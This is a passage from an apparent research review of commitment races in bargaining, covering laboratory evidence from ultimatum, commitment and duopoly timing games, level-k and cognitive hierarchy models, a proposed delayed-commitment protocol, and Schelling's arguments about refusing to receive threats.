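Over all rounds, responders earned about 1.24 euros more in the two commitment treatments than in the ultimatum game, and by the last round the advantage was more than 2 euros. When only the responder could commit, the two sides earned about the same according to the statistical results, although the paper's conclusion gives responders the higher payoff. When both could commit, proposers earned about 0.35 euros more than responders.

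Almost every pair reached agreement in the late rounds of the commitment treatments, while failures remained common in the ultimatum game. By the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ultimatum game when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both players could. Agreement was less frequent at first and rose by roughly one point a round, so some proposers in the early rounds offered less than a commitment they knew was binding, which cost both players money. A proposer facing a commitment of 7 could have earned 5 euros by giving way but got 2 by refusing.

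Mutual commitment led to agreement because players learned to make compatible demands. Two fairness rules were available. Splitting the whole 12 euros equally gives each player 6, while splitting equally what the pair gains by agreeing gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. If a proposer insisted on 7 and a responder insisted on 6, their claims would add up to 13 and both would lose, much as in Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems with different ideas of bullying. Participants settled on 6 each, but they had up to 16 meetings to discover this split. The journal version, *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026), reports the same main findings.

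Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders used their power less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the ultimatum game. They seem to base this on shares of the full 12 euros, but their own prediction measures how much more a player claims than he or she would get from a failure. Proposers in the ultimatum game offered about 40 per cent on average, so they claimed about 7.2 euros, 5.2 more than a failure would give them. A responder who commits to 6 euros claims 6 more. By this measure, responders were at least as demanding as proposers. Neither side came close to claiming all 10 euros of the possible gain.

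### Reciprocity, equal opportunity and error

Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations for the moderate demands. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes explains why people reject low offers, but they argue that it does not explain why responders' commitments cluster much more tightly around an even split than proposers' offers do, even though the two groups face nearly the same incentives.

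Quantal response can account for behaviour in the ultimatum game and for responders' commitments when only they could commit, but it fails when both sides could commit. It predicts that the proposer's commitments will be lower than the responder's because she has more to gain by waiting, but in the final round the two sides' commitments were indistinguishable.

They prefer an explanation based on reciprocity, adapted from a model by Cox and colleagues. How a player values the other's payoff depends on the best payoff the other has left available to her. If that best payoff is above an even split, she values each euro the other gets at θ euros, where θ is between 0 and 1. If it is exactly an even split, she cares only about her own payoff. If it is below an even split, she values each euro the other gets at −θ euros.

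Take a proposer who faces a commitment of c, more than 6 euros. If she gives way, she gets 12 − c and the responder gets c, which is worth 12 − c − θc to her. If she refuses, she gets 2 and the responder gets nothing. She therefore refuses when

c > 10 / (1 + θ).

With θ at two thirds, she refuses any commitment above 6. A responder in the ultimatum game with the same θ rejects offers below 10θ / (1 + θ), which is 4. So a responder who can commit asks for 6, and a proposer in the ultimatum game offers 4 and keeps 8. In both cases the player making the demand gains 6 of the 10 euros at stake. Chlaß and Miettinen say that one value of θ describes the data quite well. They also show that when both players commit, even splits are an equilibrium for any value of θ.

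In the Chicken game, the same preferences can take away the benefit of committing. A driver who throws out the steering wheel leaves the follower with at most 1, less than the 2 each gets if both swerve, so the follower wishes the leader ill. Swerving gives the follower 1 and the leader 4, which the follower values at 1 − 4θ, and crashing gives both 0. The follower therefore crashes on purpose if θ is above one quarter. A worse crash makes the follower more willing to swerve. If crashing gives each driver −20, the follower swerves unless θ is above 0.875, so a follower with θ at two thirds would crash in the first game but swerve in the second.

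The remaining explanation is that people care about having as many real options as the other player. In the ultimatum game, the proposer can choose among many divisions, while the responder can only accept or reject. A responder who commits herself also narrows the proposer's choice, and as the two sides' options become more equal, she expects less compensation for being the weaker party. Chlaß and Miettinen tested participants' moral reasoning to see whether these concerns were linked to behaviour. The results support the explanation only weakly. Responders who reasoned more in terms of equal rights set higher minimums in the ultimatum game, though the link weakened over time. Proposers who reasoned this way claimed more for themselves at first, the opposite of what the explanation suggests, and the effect had shrunk to about zero by the last round.

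### Whether shallow reasoning could explain the same commitments

Chlaß and Miettinen measured attitudes to risk, moral reasoning and personal values, but not how many steps of reasoning people use. A level-k calculation for their game predicts how people who reason only a few steps would play.

Suppose level 0 picks every offer and minimum at random from 0 to 12. A level-1 responder thinks every offer is equally likely, whatever she commits to. Committing to more than 1 euro can only make her lose offers she would want to accept, so she commits to 0 or 1. A level-1 proposer must meet the binding minimum to get an agreement, and she thinks the responder may also set a random minimum of her own. If the responder has committed to 9, the proposer offers 9, because a chance of 3 euros is better than the certain 2 she gets without an agreement. A level-2 responder expects this and commits to 9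 or 10.

Level-k players with this starting point would therefore make either tiny demands or extreme ones. A mixture of the two could average 6, but demands in the experiment clustered at 6. Assuming random play at level 0 works better for the offers in the ultimatum game, where a level-1 proposer offers 4 or 5, close to the 4.8 that proposers offered on average. It doesn't explain why responders reject such offers, since a level-1 responder would accept anything above zero.

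A fairer level 0 would bring the predictions closer to the observed behaviour. Suppose everyone thinks of a level-0 proposer as someone who splits the money equally without thinking about it. A level-1 responder then expects to be offered 6. She can commit to 6 without losing anything, but committing to 7 would lose her the whole offer. A level-2 responder realises that proposers respond to commitments and asks for 9 or 10. On this account, most of the responders stopped after one step. This fits their slow learning, since commitments rose by only about 0.01 euros a round when only the responder could commit.

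Responders who reason well might also commit to 6 if they suspect that some proposers will refuse larger demands out of spite. If a commitment to 6 is sure to succeed, a commitment to 7 earns less on average when more than one proposer in seven would refuse it. The threshold is one in four for a commitment to 8 and two in five for a commitment to 10. A responder who expects spiteful refusals may therefore make the same choice as one who has not thought past an even split.

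An experiment could distinguish fear of spite from a failure to see that a commitment can force a concession. It would replace the proposer with a computer that accepts any deal leaving it more than 2 euros, and tell the responders so. Someone who had held back for fear of spite would now ask for 9, while someone who had not seen the force of a commitment would still ask for about 6. Chen, Fong and Lin used computer opponents to remove a similar doubt in ring games. A person might still ask a computer for 6 out of habit, so the experiment would need a few practice rounds.

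Proposers' behaviour when both sides could commit is a clearer sign of limited planning. A proposer who commits to 6 gains nothing over waiting, and if the responder commits to 7, she gets 2 euros instead of the 5 she would have got by waiting. In the model, no player above level 0 has a reason to do this. By the late rounds the mistake cost little, since nearly all responders had settled on 5 or 6. Some proposers may have committed to show that they wanted a fair split. Whatever their motive, they committed with no prospect of influencing the responders, although influencing the other side is the only reason to commit in the usual account of a race.

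Shallow reasoning less easily explains why some proposers refused to give way to a commitment they could see. As in Chicken, a player facing a binding commitment only has to compare two payoffs. A proposer who still chooses the lower payoff is either making a mistake or cares about something besides the money.

### Rivals who never back down

In the experiments above, a rule fixed by the experimenter makes the commitment binding. A bargainer can also get the benefit of a commitment from a reputation for stubbornness. Abreu and Gul modelled this in 2000 with obstinate types, bargainers who insist on a fixed demand whatever the other side does. Suppose a few people are obstinate and demand 70 per cent. If nobody imitated them, anyone who asked for 70 per cent would have to be obstinate, and sensible opponents would give in. Ordinary bargainers would then gain by making the same demand. In equilibrium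 some of them do, their opponents can't tell which type they are facing, and both sides hold out for a while before one gives way.

In the theory, an imitator has to expect her opponent to mistake her for an obstinate type and to act on that belief, which takes considerable strategic reasoning. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, implemented the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types. Participants imitated these types, as the theory broadly predicts. The experimenters also found evidence of what they call complementary types, players who open by asking for no more than an obstinate opponent would leave them.

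Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested whether people stop imitating obstinate players when doing so is no longer profitable. Pairs took turns making offers over a sum that shrank by 10 per cent after each round. Two selfish players who knew each other to be rational would agree at once, with the first proposer taking about 53 per cent. In some sessions a quarter of the participants' opponents were robots that always demanded 70 per cent, and everyone knew this. In some sessions either player could also walk away, leaving each with a third of the current sum.

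Being able to leave should stop people from pretending to be robots. A robot offers its opponent 30 per cent, less than the third she can get by leaving. A person who demands 70 per cent therefore drives a sensible opponent away and gets only a third, when an ordinary demand would have earned about half. The table gives the percentage of people's opening demands that were above two thirds, excluding the first three games. In the sessions with robots and no right to leave, nearly all such demands were for exactly 70 per cent.

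| | Could not walk away | Could walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Robots among the opponents | about 45 | 13 |
| No robots | 11 | 10 |

Heggedal and colleagues take the 10 to 13 per cent in the other three groups as the share of people who are stubborn anyway. Roughly another third of the participants imitated the robots when it might benefit them and stopped when it would not. They recognised the type, saw that others would recognise it too, and judged whether those others would give in. Deliberate commitment takes two steps of reasoning in the version of Chicken where level-0 players commit at random. If imitation also takes two steps, a third is a little below the 44 per cent of players that a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps puts at level 2 or above. The comparison is rough, because participants had already played several games and knew that the robots existed.

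When there were no robots, participants hardly ever imitated obstinate bargainers. Heggedal and colleagues think this is because participants had no shared idea of what an obstinate person would demand. Every session included a button for demanding 70 per cent, so having that option was not enough. A bargainer who wants to pass for stubborn needs the other side to know what a stubborn person would demand, and outside the laboratory nobody announces this.

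Imitation also makes the demand less informative. If only the naturally stubborn 13 per cent of people asked for 70 per cent, a responder hearing that demand would be 72 per cent sure that she was facing a robot. With 45 per cent of people asking for it, the figure falls to 43 per cent. Whether she should accept depends on how many of the imitators will back down. Accepting at once gives her 30 per cent of the original sum. If she refuses and asks for 53 per cent of what is left, she gets about 47 per cent of the original sum when the other player gives in, and about 24 per cent when the other player insists and she accepts a round later. If half the human demanders give in, refusing is worth about 31 per cent to her and accepting 30, so she has almost no reason to prefer either, and delays can arise even between people who all understand the game.

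The estimate of one half is a guess based on sessions without robots, where half of those who opened with a demand above two thirds made another such demand if the bargaining reached a third round. Heggedal and colleagues collected this figure for a different purpose, to address the doubt that their stubborn participants were really level-0 players making random demands. A player choosing at random from the whole range would demand more than two thirds only a third of the time. People who repeat a high demand half the time look somewhat more determined than that, but few games lasted that long, and some of the participants may well have been choosing carelessly.

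Most responders walked away when a proposer offered them less than a third, which made sense. But in two-person games, 16 to 18 per cent of matches ended with the responder walking away at once, and some of those responders lost money by doing so. Heggedal and colleagues attribute much of this to a dislike of unequal offers. Letting people walk away reduced delay but did not raise bargainers' total earnings, because they used the option too often. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, distinguish hard leverage, which comes from a binding commitment, from soft leverage, which comes from appealing to an obvious focal point such as an equal split. A leader who relies on hard leverage may still face a follower who would rather lose money than accept much less than the focal point suggests.

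## Committing first when rivals reason to different depths

In the bargaining experiments, the rules fixed who could commit and when. In a commitment race, each agent must also choose whether to bind itself early or wait to see what its rival does. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto appear to be the only researchers who have fitted a depth-of-reasoning model to how people make that choice. In their laboratory market, equilibrium theory predicts that one firm will lead and the other follow, but this almost never happened.

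### Two firms and two periods

Hamilton and Slutsky introduced the action commitment game in 1990. Two firms make the same product, and each chooses its quantity in either the first or the second period. A firm that chooses in the first period cannot change its quantity later and does not know whether its rival is also choosing early. A firm that waits learns its rival's quantity, or that the rival also waited, and then chooses its own. The firms sell nothing until both periods are over, so the only benefit of choosing early is the chance to influence the other firm.

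Huck, Müller and Normann tested the game experimentally in *To commit or not to commit* (1999, published in a journal in 2002). In their version, each unit costs 6 to make and sells for 30 minus the total number of units the two firms make, so the profit per unit is 24 minus that total. The table gives the profits from three possible plans, with the row firm's first. A firm that waits chooses the most profitable response to what it sees, which is to make 6 units if the rival has committed to 12. If both wait, each makes 8 units.

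| | Rival commits to 12 | Rival commits to 8 | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to 12 | 0, 0 | 48, 32 | 72, 36 |
| Commit to 8 | 32, 48 | 64, 64 | 64, 64 |
| Wait | 36, 72 | 64, 64 | 64, 64 |

If one firm commits to 12 and the other waits, neither gains by changing its plan. Both firms committing to 8 is also an equilibrium, but waiting never earns less than committing to 8 and earns more if the rival commits to 12. Hamilton and Slutsky exclude equilibria that rely on a plan with this weakness, leaving only those where one firm leads with 12 and the other follows with 6. Their theory does not determine which firm leads.

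In the market game, as in Chicken, each player wants to be the only one to commit, and two leaders do badly. But two firms that both wait earn 64 each, not much less than a leader, while two level-1 drivers who both wait crash. Firms therefore have less reason than drivers to hurry.

Huck and colleagues' version also has an equilibrium in which each firm commits to 10 with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits. Both firms would then commit in 16 per cent of markets, earning 40 each.

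### What the students did

Thirty students at Humboldt University in Berlin played the game in November 1998, in three groups of ten. They played 30 rounds, each against a randomly chosen member of their group, and could produce any whole number of units from 3 to 15. After each round they saw when the other firm had decided, how much it had produced and what it had earned. The computer network broke down in one group's last round, leaving data from 445 markets.

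Only four of the 445 (0.9 per cent) ended in the equilibrium, with one firm committing to 12 and the other replying with 6. Three of those four came in the first five rounds, so the students did not learn to play the equilibrium with practice.

Firms committed early in 61 per cent of their decisions, and in 38 per cent of markets both firms committed without seeing the other's choice. But most of these commitments were moderate. About 26 per cent of early choices were for 8 units and another 26 per cent for 10, compared with 10 per cent for the full 12. In about 24 per cent of markets, both firms produced 8 or 9 units, whether they decided early or late.

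Students who made a moderate commitment of 8 earned 59.4 on average, more than with any other first-period choice. Those who waited earned 53.5, those who committed to 10 earned 52.2, and those who committed to 12 earned only 32.5, less than half of the 72 that a leader gets in equilibrium.

### Solving the market game level by level

In Carvalho and Santos-Pinto's model, a level 0 firm chooses at random among 14 options, which are waiting and committing early to any one of 13 quantities. It therefore commits early 13 times out of 14. If it waits, it later picks a quantity at random, whatever the other firm has done.

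A level-1 firm thinks that every rival behaves like this. If it commits early, its best quantity is 8, which earns 56 on average. If it waits, it nearly always sees the rival's quantity and can choose the best reply, so waiting earns 59.4 on average. The level-1 firm therefore waits, like the level-1 driver in Chicken, since committing cannot influence a random rival. If it finds that the rival has waited too, it makes 8, the best reply to a random quantity that averages 9.

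A level-2 firm thinks that the rest are a mixture of level 0 and level 1. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average of τ steps, it puts the share at level 0 at 1/(1 + τ) and the share at level 1 at τ/(1 + τ). A level-1 rival replies to a commitment of 10 by making 7, which gives the leader 70, and if the level-2 firm waits instead, both make 8 and earn 64. A level-0 rival gives the level-2 firm 59.36 on average if it waits and 49.92 if it commits to 10. The two expected profits are

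waiting: (59.36 + 64τ) / (1 + τ)

committing to 10: (49.92 + 70τ) / (1 + τ).

A level-2 firm gains 6 by committing against a level-1 rival and loses 9.4 against a level-0 rival. Committing is worthwhile only if the firm thinks at least 61 per cent of its rivals are at level 1, which requires a τ of about 1.57 or more. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto give the threshold as 1.58.

The same comparison shows why the level-2 firm commits to 10 rather than 12 unless τ is above 7. Committing to 12 earns 72 against a level-1 rival, only 2 more than committing to 10, but it earns 36 against a level-0 rival, which is 14 less. The table gives the level-2 firm's expected profit from each plan.

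| τ | Wait | Commit to 10 | Commit to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| 1.29 | 62.0 | 61.2 | 56.3 |
| 1.69 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| 3.00 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| 8.00 | 63.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |

In the Chicken game with a commitment stage, a level-2 player commits even when τ is only about 0.13, because a level-1 rival that sees no commitment goes straight, and waiting then earns 1 instead of 4. In the market, by contrast, a level-1 rival that sees no commitment produces a reasonable quantity. How much reasoning a population needs before anyone commits on purpose therefore depends heavily on what happens when nobody commits.

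Deeper reasoners do not always commit. When τ is 1.69, a level-3 firm expects so many level-2 rivals to have already committed to 10 that it prefers to wait. When τ is 1.29, level-2 firms wait, so a level-3 firm expects 68 per cent of its rivals to be followers (levels 1 and 2) and commits to 10.

### Estimates and errors

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto estimate τ at 1.29 for the first five rounds and 1.69 for all 30, compared with the 1.5 that Camerer, Ho and Chong found for other games. They rely mainly on the first five rounds, because cognitive hierarchy models are meant to describe people who are new to a game. A τ of 1.29 is below the threshold of 1.58, so if nobody made mistakes, level-2 firms would wait. Only level-0 firms and the few at level 3 or above would then commit early, accounting for at most 40 per cent of choices, but the students committed early in 56 per cent of their choices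 in the first five rounds.

Quantal response fills this gap. In the fitted model, a firm above level 0 chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(λ × expected profit).

When λ is 0, a firm chooses at random, and as λ grows it settles on the best option. The estimate for the first five rounds is 0.62, which makes an option 1.9 times as likely to be chosen as one that earns one unit less profit. Errors are common because the plans in the table differ so little in profit. In the fitted model, level-1 firms commit early 31.5 per cent of the time and level-2 firms 47.6 per cent, usually to 8 or 9 units. The model predicts that 56.5 per cent of choices are early, almost exactly the observed share. It also predicts many early commitments to 8, which the error-free version could not produce.

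The errors also change what firms expect of one another. A level-2 firm now expects some level-1 rivals to commit by accident, which leaves it fewer followers to influence. In the fitted model for the first five rounds, waiting is the most likely option at every level above 0. More profitable options are always more likely in this model, so waiting is also the most profitable option at those levels, and each early commitment is a mistake or a random choice. The mistakes are small, since for a level-3 firm committing to 8 is worth only about 1 less than waiting. The fit depends very little on level-2 leaders who commit because they expect level-1 rivals to give way. About two thirds of the early commitments come from levels 0 and 1, which are not trying to influence anyone.

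The comparison model is a noisy version of equilibrium in which some firms commit to 10 with probability 2/5 and otherwise wait, some always commit to 8, and the rest choose at random. The estimated shares of these three types in the first five rounds are 30, 8 and 62 per cent. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto measure fit by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what people actually did. Random play scores −519.4 on the first five rounds, and no model could score above −336.6. The cognitive hierarchy scores −400.8, which closes 65 per cent of that gap, and the noisy equilibrium scores −422.7, which closes 53 per cent. Over all 30 rounds, the hierarchy closes 62 per cent of the gap and the noisy equilibrium 46 per cent. Each model has two free parameters, so the number of parameters does not explain the hierarchy's better fit.

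Even so, the comparison is weak evidence that differences in depth produce the pattern. Mistakes in the noisy equilibrium model are completely random, while those in the hierarchy are more common when they reduce the player's payoff less, and this may explain some of the hierarchy's better fit. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto did not test a quantal response model in which everyone reasons equally far. Their method also estimates the mixture of levels that best fits the pairs of decisions without assigning a level to each student, so nobody knows whether the students who led would have reasoned two steps in a ring game.

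The result also depends on how level 0 chooses. Battigalli's *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form* examines Lin and Palfrey's observation that a cognitive hierarchy can make different predictions for the same sequential game depending on how the modeller writes it down. In the market game, Huck and colleagues' instructions told students to choose a period first and then a quantity. If level 0 does the same, and picks each period with equal probability, it waits half the time rather than once in 14. A level-2 firm then gains less from waiting, because it less often has a quantity to respond to, and the threshold for committing falls from 1.57 to 1.31. The estimate of 1.29 would then be almost at the threshold, though a new fit might also change the estimate.

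### How attempts to lead failed

The table shows the percentage of markets in which attempts to lead succeeded or failed over all 30 rounds. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto count any early commitment to 10, 11 or 12 as an attempt to lead. A follower punishes the leader if it produces more than its most profitable reply.

| Outcome | Observed | Cognitive hierarchy | Noisy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
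| Leader at 12, follower at 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Leader at 10 or 11, follower at 7 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Both firms lead | 6.3 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| One leads, the other commits early to 8 or 9 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Follower punishes the leader | 11.9 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Attempts to lead failed in one of the last three ways in about 31 per cent of markets and succeeded in about 7 per cent. The cognitive hierarchy underestimates how often each of these outcomes occurs. The noisy equilibrium's predictions are closer for three of them, while the hierarchy's are closer for punishment and, very slightly, for a leader at 12 with a follower at 6. The hierarchy fits better overall because of other parts of the data, such as markets in which both firms waited and then made 8 or 9.

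The collisions between two leaders look most like a commitment race. They occurred in 10.7 per cent of the first 75 markets and about 5 per cent of later ones. Without errors, a hierarchy with τ at 1.69 would put 26 per cent of firms at level 2, all committing to 10, and two of them would meet in 7 per cent of markets. That is close to the observed 6.3 per cent, but in this error-free version almost nobody would commit early to 8, the most common early choice. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in Endogenous Timing Games*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that the model predicts double leadership and punished leaders very well but predicts too few early moves. The published version has the opposite strengths, so how well the model explains failed races seems to depend on details of its setup.

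Punishment became more common as students gained experience. Students who had waited punished 5 of 15 leaders in the first five rounds and 48 of 72 in later rounds. Regressions by Huck and colleagues show the same trend. When the leader made 12 units, the average reply was about 8 in the first half of the experiment and 10 in the second, although the most profitable reply was 6. A follower that makes 10 instead of 6 cuts its own profit from 36 to 20 and the leader's from 72 to 24. Three students waited in almost every round and mostly copied the leader's quantity.

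Limited reasoning does not explain why these followers refused to give way, since even a level-1 follower gives way to a visible, binding commitment. If they had been confused, practice should have moved them towards the profitable reply, but it moved them away from it. Huck and colleagues conclude that followers dislike earning less than the leader and learned to reward restraint and punish greed. They also found that followers punished more harshly than in an earlier experiment where the researchers assigned the roles. People may resent a rival more for choosing to lead than for being assigned to lead.

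*Making Sense of the Experimental Evidence on Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Markets* (Santos-Pinto, 2008) develops the idea that players dislike unequal profits. For illustration, suppose that a firm earning less than its rival values an outcome at its own profit minus half the gap. If the leader has committed to 12, a follower that makes 6 earns 36 and trails by 36, which it values at 18. If it makes 8, it earns 32 and trails by 16, which it values at 24. The follower therefore makes 8, and the leader earns 48 instead of 72. If the leader has committed to 10, the same follower makes 9 and the leader earns 50. If the leader has committed to 8, the follower also makes 8 and the leader earns 64, so a firm that expects such followers has no reason to commit to more.

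Santos-Pinto finds that a strong enough dislike of inequality rules out every equilibrium with one leader and one follower, and allows outcomes in which both firms make 8, both hold back or both lead. Dislike of inequality does not explain why some pairs both waited and then made 8 or 9, which happened in 4.5 per cent of markets. The cognitive hierarchy model does, because level-1 firms wait to see what their rivals do. Another possible explanation is that committing to 8 is safer than trying to lead, but this does not explain the pairs that waited or those that both led. No single explanation covers the data. Most plausibly, limited foresight affected when the students committed, while fairness affected how they replied.

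Huck and colleagues also ran a simpler game, in which 40 other students played ten rounds and could make only 6, 8 or 12 units. The students committed early in just 34 per cent of their choices. No two firms both committed to 12. In 27 of the 200 markets, one firm committed to 12 while its rival waited, but the follower made 6 in only 10 of them and made more in the other 17. Huck and colleagues argue that the equilibrium prediction therefore cannot have failed because the larger game was complex. But the cognitive hierarchy also predicts less leading in the simpler game. A level-2 firm cannot commit to 10 there, so it must risk 12 or wait. The calculation above, repeated for three quantities, implies that it should risk 12 only if τ is above about 2.5. Few estimates from laboratory games are that high, so level-2 firms would normally wait.

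### A delay before commitments bind

Two leaders make conflicting commitments because each binds itself before it can learn about the other. A proposed protocol called Boomerang would make each commitment binding only after a fixed period, during which the agent could withdraw it. The protocol needs a system that many agents share, such as a blockchain or an international body, to record the time of each commitment.

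Before the period ends, each agent submits its final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The decision is encoded so that nobody can read it until the agent reveals it afterwards. The agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, for example by withdrawing only if the earlier agent does not. The earlier agent may not do the same, which prevents each from waiting for the other. Anyone who learns a decision too soon can cancel the commitment, so an agent cannot make its commitment binding early by showing its rival the decision.

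Without the protocol, two level-2 players in Chicken both throw out their steering wheels and crash. Under the protocol, one commitment reaches the register slightly before the other, and both drivers learn this while they can still withdraw. The table gives the later driver's payoff for each possible decision, assuming a driver who has withdrawn swerves when the other is bound.

| Later driver's decision | Earlier driver keeps its commitment | Earlier driver withdraws |
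|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0 | 4 |
| Withdraw | 1 | ordinary Chicken, at most 4 |
| Withdraw only if the earlier driver keeps | 1 | 4 |

The conditional decision is at least as good as the other two in both columns. The later driver can see this from its own payoffs, without knowing what the earlier driver is thinking. This helps because a level-2 player can explain a rival's commitment only as random behaviour. Suppose the later driver believes this, and expects the earlier driver to keep its commitment half the time and to drive at random if it withdraws. The conditional decision and withdrawing outright are then each worth 1.5, and keeping the commitment is worth 1, so this belief gives the later driver no reason to avoid the conditional decision.

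If the later driver makes the conditional decision, the earlier driver's choice affects only who wins. If the earlier driver keeps its commitment, it gets 4 and the later driver gets 1. If it withdraws, perhaps because it also takes its rival for a random player, the later driver stays bound and the payoffs are reversed. Either way, the drivers average 2.5 each instead of 0, and neither has to reason further than before.

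The protocol would also lead more players to try to commit first. In the original game, a level-3 player waits because it expects a committed rival, and committing too would cause a crash. Under the protocol, it gets 4 if it registers first, 1 if it registers second, and at most 1 if it waits. It therefore loses nothing by committing and has good reason to do so quickly. The delay does not help two level-1 players, who crash without either having committed.

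A delay works only if it is longer than the time agents take to discover and check each other's commitments. In DiGiovanni's example of two AIs that both lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource, the delay would have to outlast the verification that caused the clash. Agents would also have to use the shared system, but one that binds itself elsewhere without a delay can gain an advantage over those that comply. An agent could also cheat by publicly announcing its decision and paying a reliable third party to encode and submit it. If the rival trusts the third party, it has reason to believe the announcement, but it cannot cancel the commitment because it has not seen the submitted decision.

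In the Berlin market, a delay might have helped the 28 pairs in which both firms tried to lead and the 56 in which one firm led while the other committed to 8 or 9. It would not have helped the 53 leaders whose followers knew about the commitment and punished them anyway. A later driver who felt as those followers did could keep their own commitment even though they knew the earlier driver might keep theirs.

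## Refusing to learn what a rival has committed to

The followers who punished leaders in the Berlin market had seen the commitment and understood it. A commitment can also fail because it has no effect on the follower's decision. The follower may not have seen it, may not have understood what it rules out, or may have arranged in advance not to see it. In each case, the rival gives up its freedom to act without influencing the follower. Some writers on commitment races go further and argue that an agent can gain by knowing less about the others.

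### Threats that never arrive

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that a threat is useless unless its intended victim receives it. A parent's threat to give a crying child something to cry about fails if the child is crying too loudly to hear it. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling also raises the idea of a law, which he calls perhaps impractical, that would confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper had nobody to ask for a ransom.

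The threatener also has to prove that he is committed, and words alone can't do that. A man on the telephone can say that he has a loaded gun but can't prove it. A follower can therefore talk to a rival without being influenced by the rival's commitments, as long as no evidence of them reaches the follower.

Refusing to learn of a threat protects the follower only if the threatener knows about the refusal. A threatener who wrongly thinks he has been heard may commit himself, fail to influence the follower, and have to carry out the threat, which harms both sides. In Schelling's example, soldiers sent to put down a riot do better than local police partly because, as outsiders, they are poor at picking up the crowd's threats. But they should also keep moving, avoid eye contact and act as if they can't tell one rioter from another, so that the crowd can see they aren't taking in its threats.

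For the same reason, disbelief and stubbornness help only if the victim shows them before the threatener commits himself. A victim who happens to be out of town when a committed threat arrives gains nothing. Schelling thinks real ignorance may work best because it is more convincing than pretence. But if it fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum review of the book, retells his story of two parachutists who land apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. She waits on her hill while the other spends two days climbing towards her, and he finds out afterwards that she broke the receiver on purpose. She still needed the transmitter, because without it he would not have known where to walk.

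### What binding is worth against each of them

In Chicken, suppose that a driver who never saw a rival's commitment to go straight swerves with probability s. The committed rival gets 4s on average, the same as from going straight without a commitment. Swerving would have given the rival 1 + s, so the commitment gains nothing and loses 1 − 3s if s is below one third. A level-1 driver who has never thought of commitments goes straight when they see none, so s is 0 and the committed rival gets 0 instead of 1.

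A driver who sees the commitment but doesn't understand it is harder to predict. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls how British and American diplomats in the early 1950s tried to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister, about the damage his oil policy might do to his country. They were apparently unsure whether he understood them. Schelling compares this to threatening a new puppy with a beating if it wets the floor. It is hard to tell from such reports whether a person failed to understand or found it useful to seem not to, and Schelling lists cultivating an inability to understand among the tactics that weaken a threat.

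A missing steering wheel is hard to misread, but a penalty is easier to misread, and a level-1 follower ignores it and crashes. Other followers who don't understand the penalty swerve whatever the leader does, so the leader gets 4 against them with or without it.

The leader can sometimes do the reasoning that the follower can't. Schelling discusses a man who has a bear by the tail and would let go if the bear could promise not to attack. He imagines a bear that chooses sensibly among the options it perceives but can't work out what a partner would choose, so the man has to explain the choice to the bear explicitly. Similarly, a leader could explain that it would now do worse by swerving than by crashing, which leaves the follower to choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. This helps only if the follower believes that the leader cares about its own payoffs, which a level-1 follower doesn't believe.

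If a driver arranges not to see the rival's commitment and lets the rival know, the rival's expected payoffs are the same as against a driver who never saw: 4s from binding itself, and the better of 4s and 1 + s from staying free. But this rival knows in time that the driver won't see, so it has no reason to throw out its wheel, and the two are back in ordinary Chicken. If they play its mixed equilibrium, each gets 4/3 on average. The driver who refused to look then gets a third of a point more than a follower who looks and yields, while the rival gets 4/3 instead of 4. They also sometimes crash, which a follower who looked would have avoided.

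### Choosing not to see a demand

Poulsen and Roos tested whether people would make this move in a bargaining game at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. Player A demanded part of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the two demands totaled 100 or less, each player got what they had asked for. Otherwise both got nothing. If B sees a demand of 99, B can do no better than ask for 1, so in theory A takes nearly everything. If B can't see A's demand, the players are in effect choosing at the same time, and an even split is the obvious choice. B should therefore refuse to look, as long as A knows that B has refused.

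Three treatments varied what A knew. In the first, B chose whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. In the second, B chose at the same point, but A never learned the choice. In the third, B chose only after A made the demand. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each. The table shows average points over all rounds.

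| | B refused to look | A's demand if B refused / looked | B's earnings if B refused / looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knew B's choice | 70.7% | 49.6 / 63.3 | 46.3 / 31.2 |
| A did not know it | 18.2% | 59.9 / 59.9 | 21.4 / 33.7 |
| B chose after A's demand | 11.2% | 59.5 / 59.5 | 25.9 / 34.6 |

When A knew that B had refused to look, A asked for exactly 50 in about nine cases out of ten, and B did much the same. Refusing in secret was a mistake, because A still asked for about 60 while B, without seeing A's claim, asked for about 49, and the claims often clashed. Together they earned 45 points out of 100, compared with 80 when B looked.

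B's refusal to look did not hurt A in the first treatment. A earned 46.1 points on average against a B who refused and 45.9 against one who looked, because players who saw a greedy demand often made the deal fail. In a further treatment, where B always saw the demand, about 22 per cent of Bs asked for more than the remaining 35 when A had demanded 65, and 70 per cent asked for too much when A had demanded 80. At those rates, A would earn about 51 points on average by demanding 65, hardly more than from an even split. B's gain from refusing came mostly from deals that no longer failed. In Chicken, by contrast, the leader's advantage is large if followers yield, so a leader would have more reason to find a way to get its message through.

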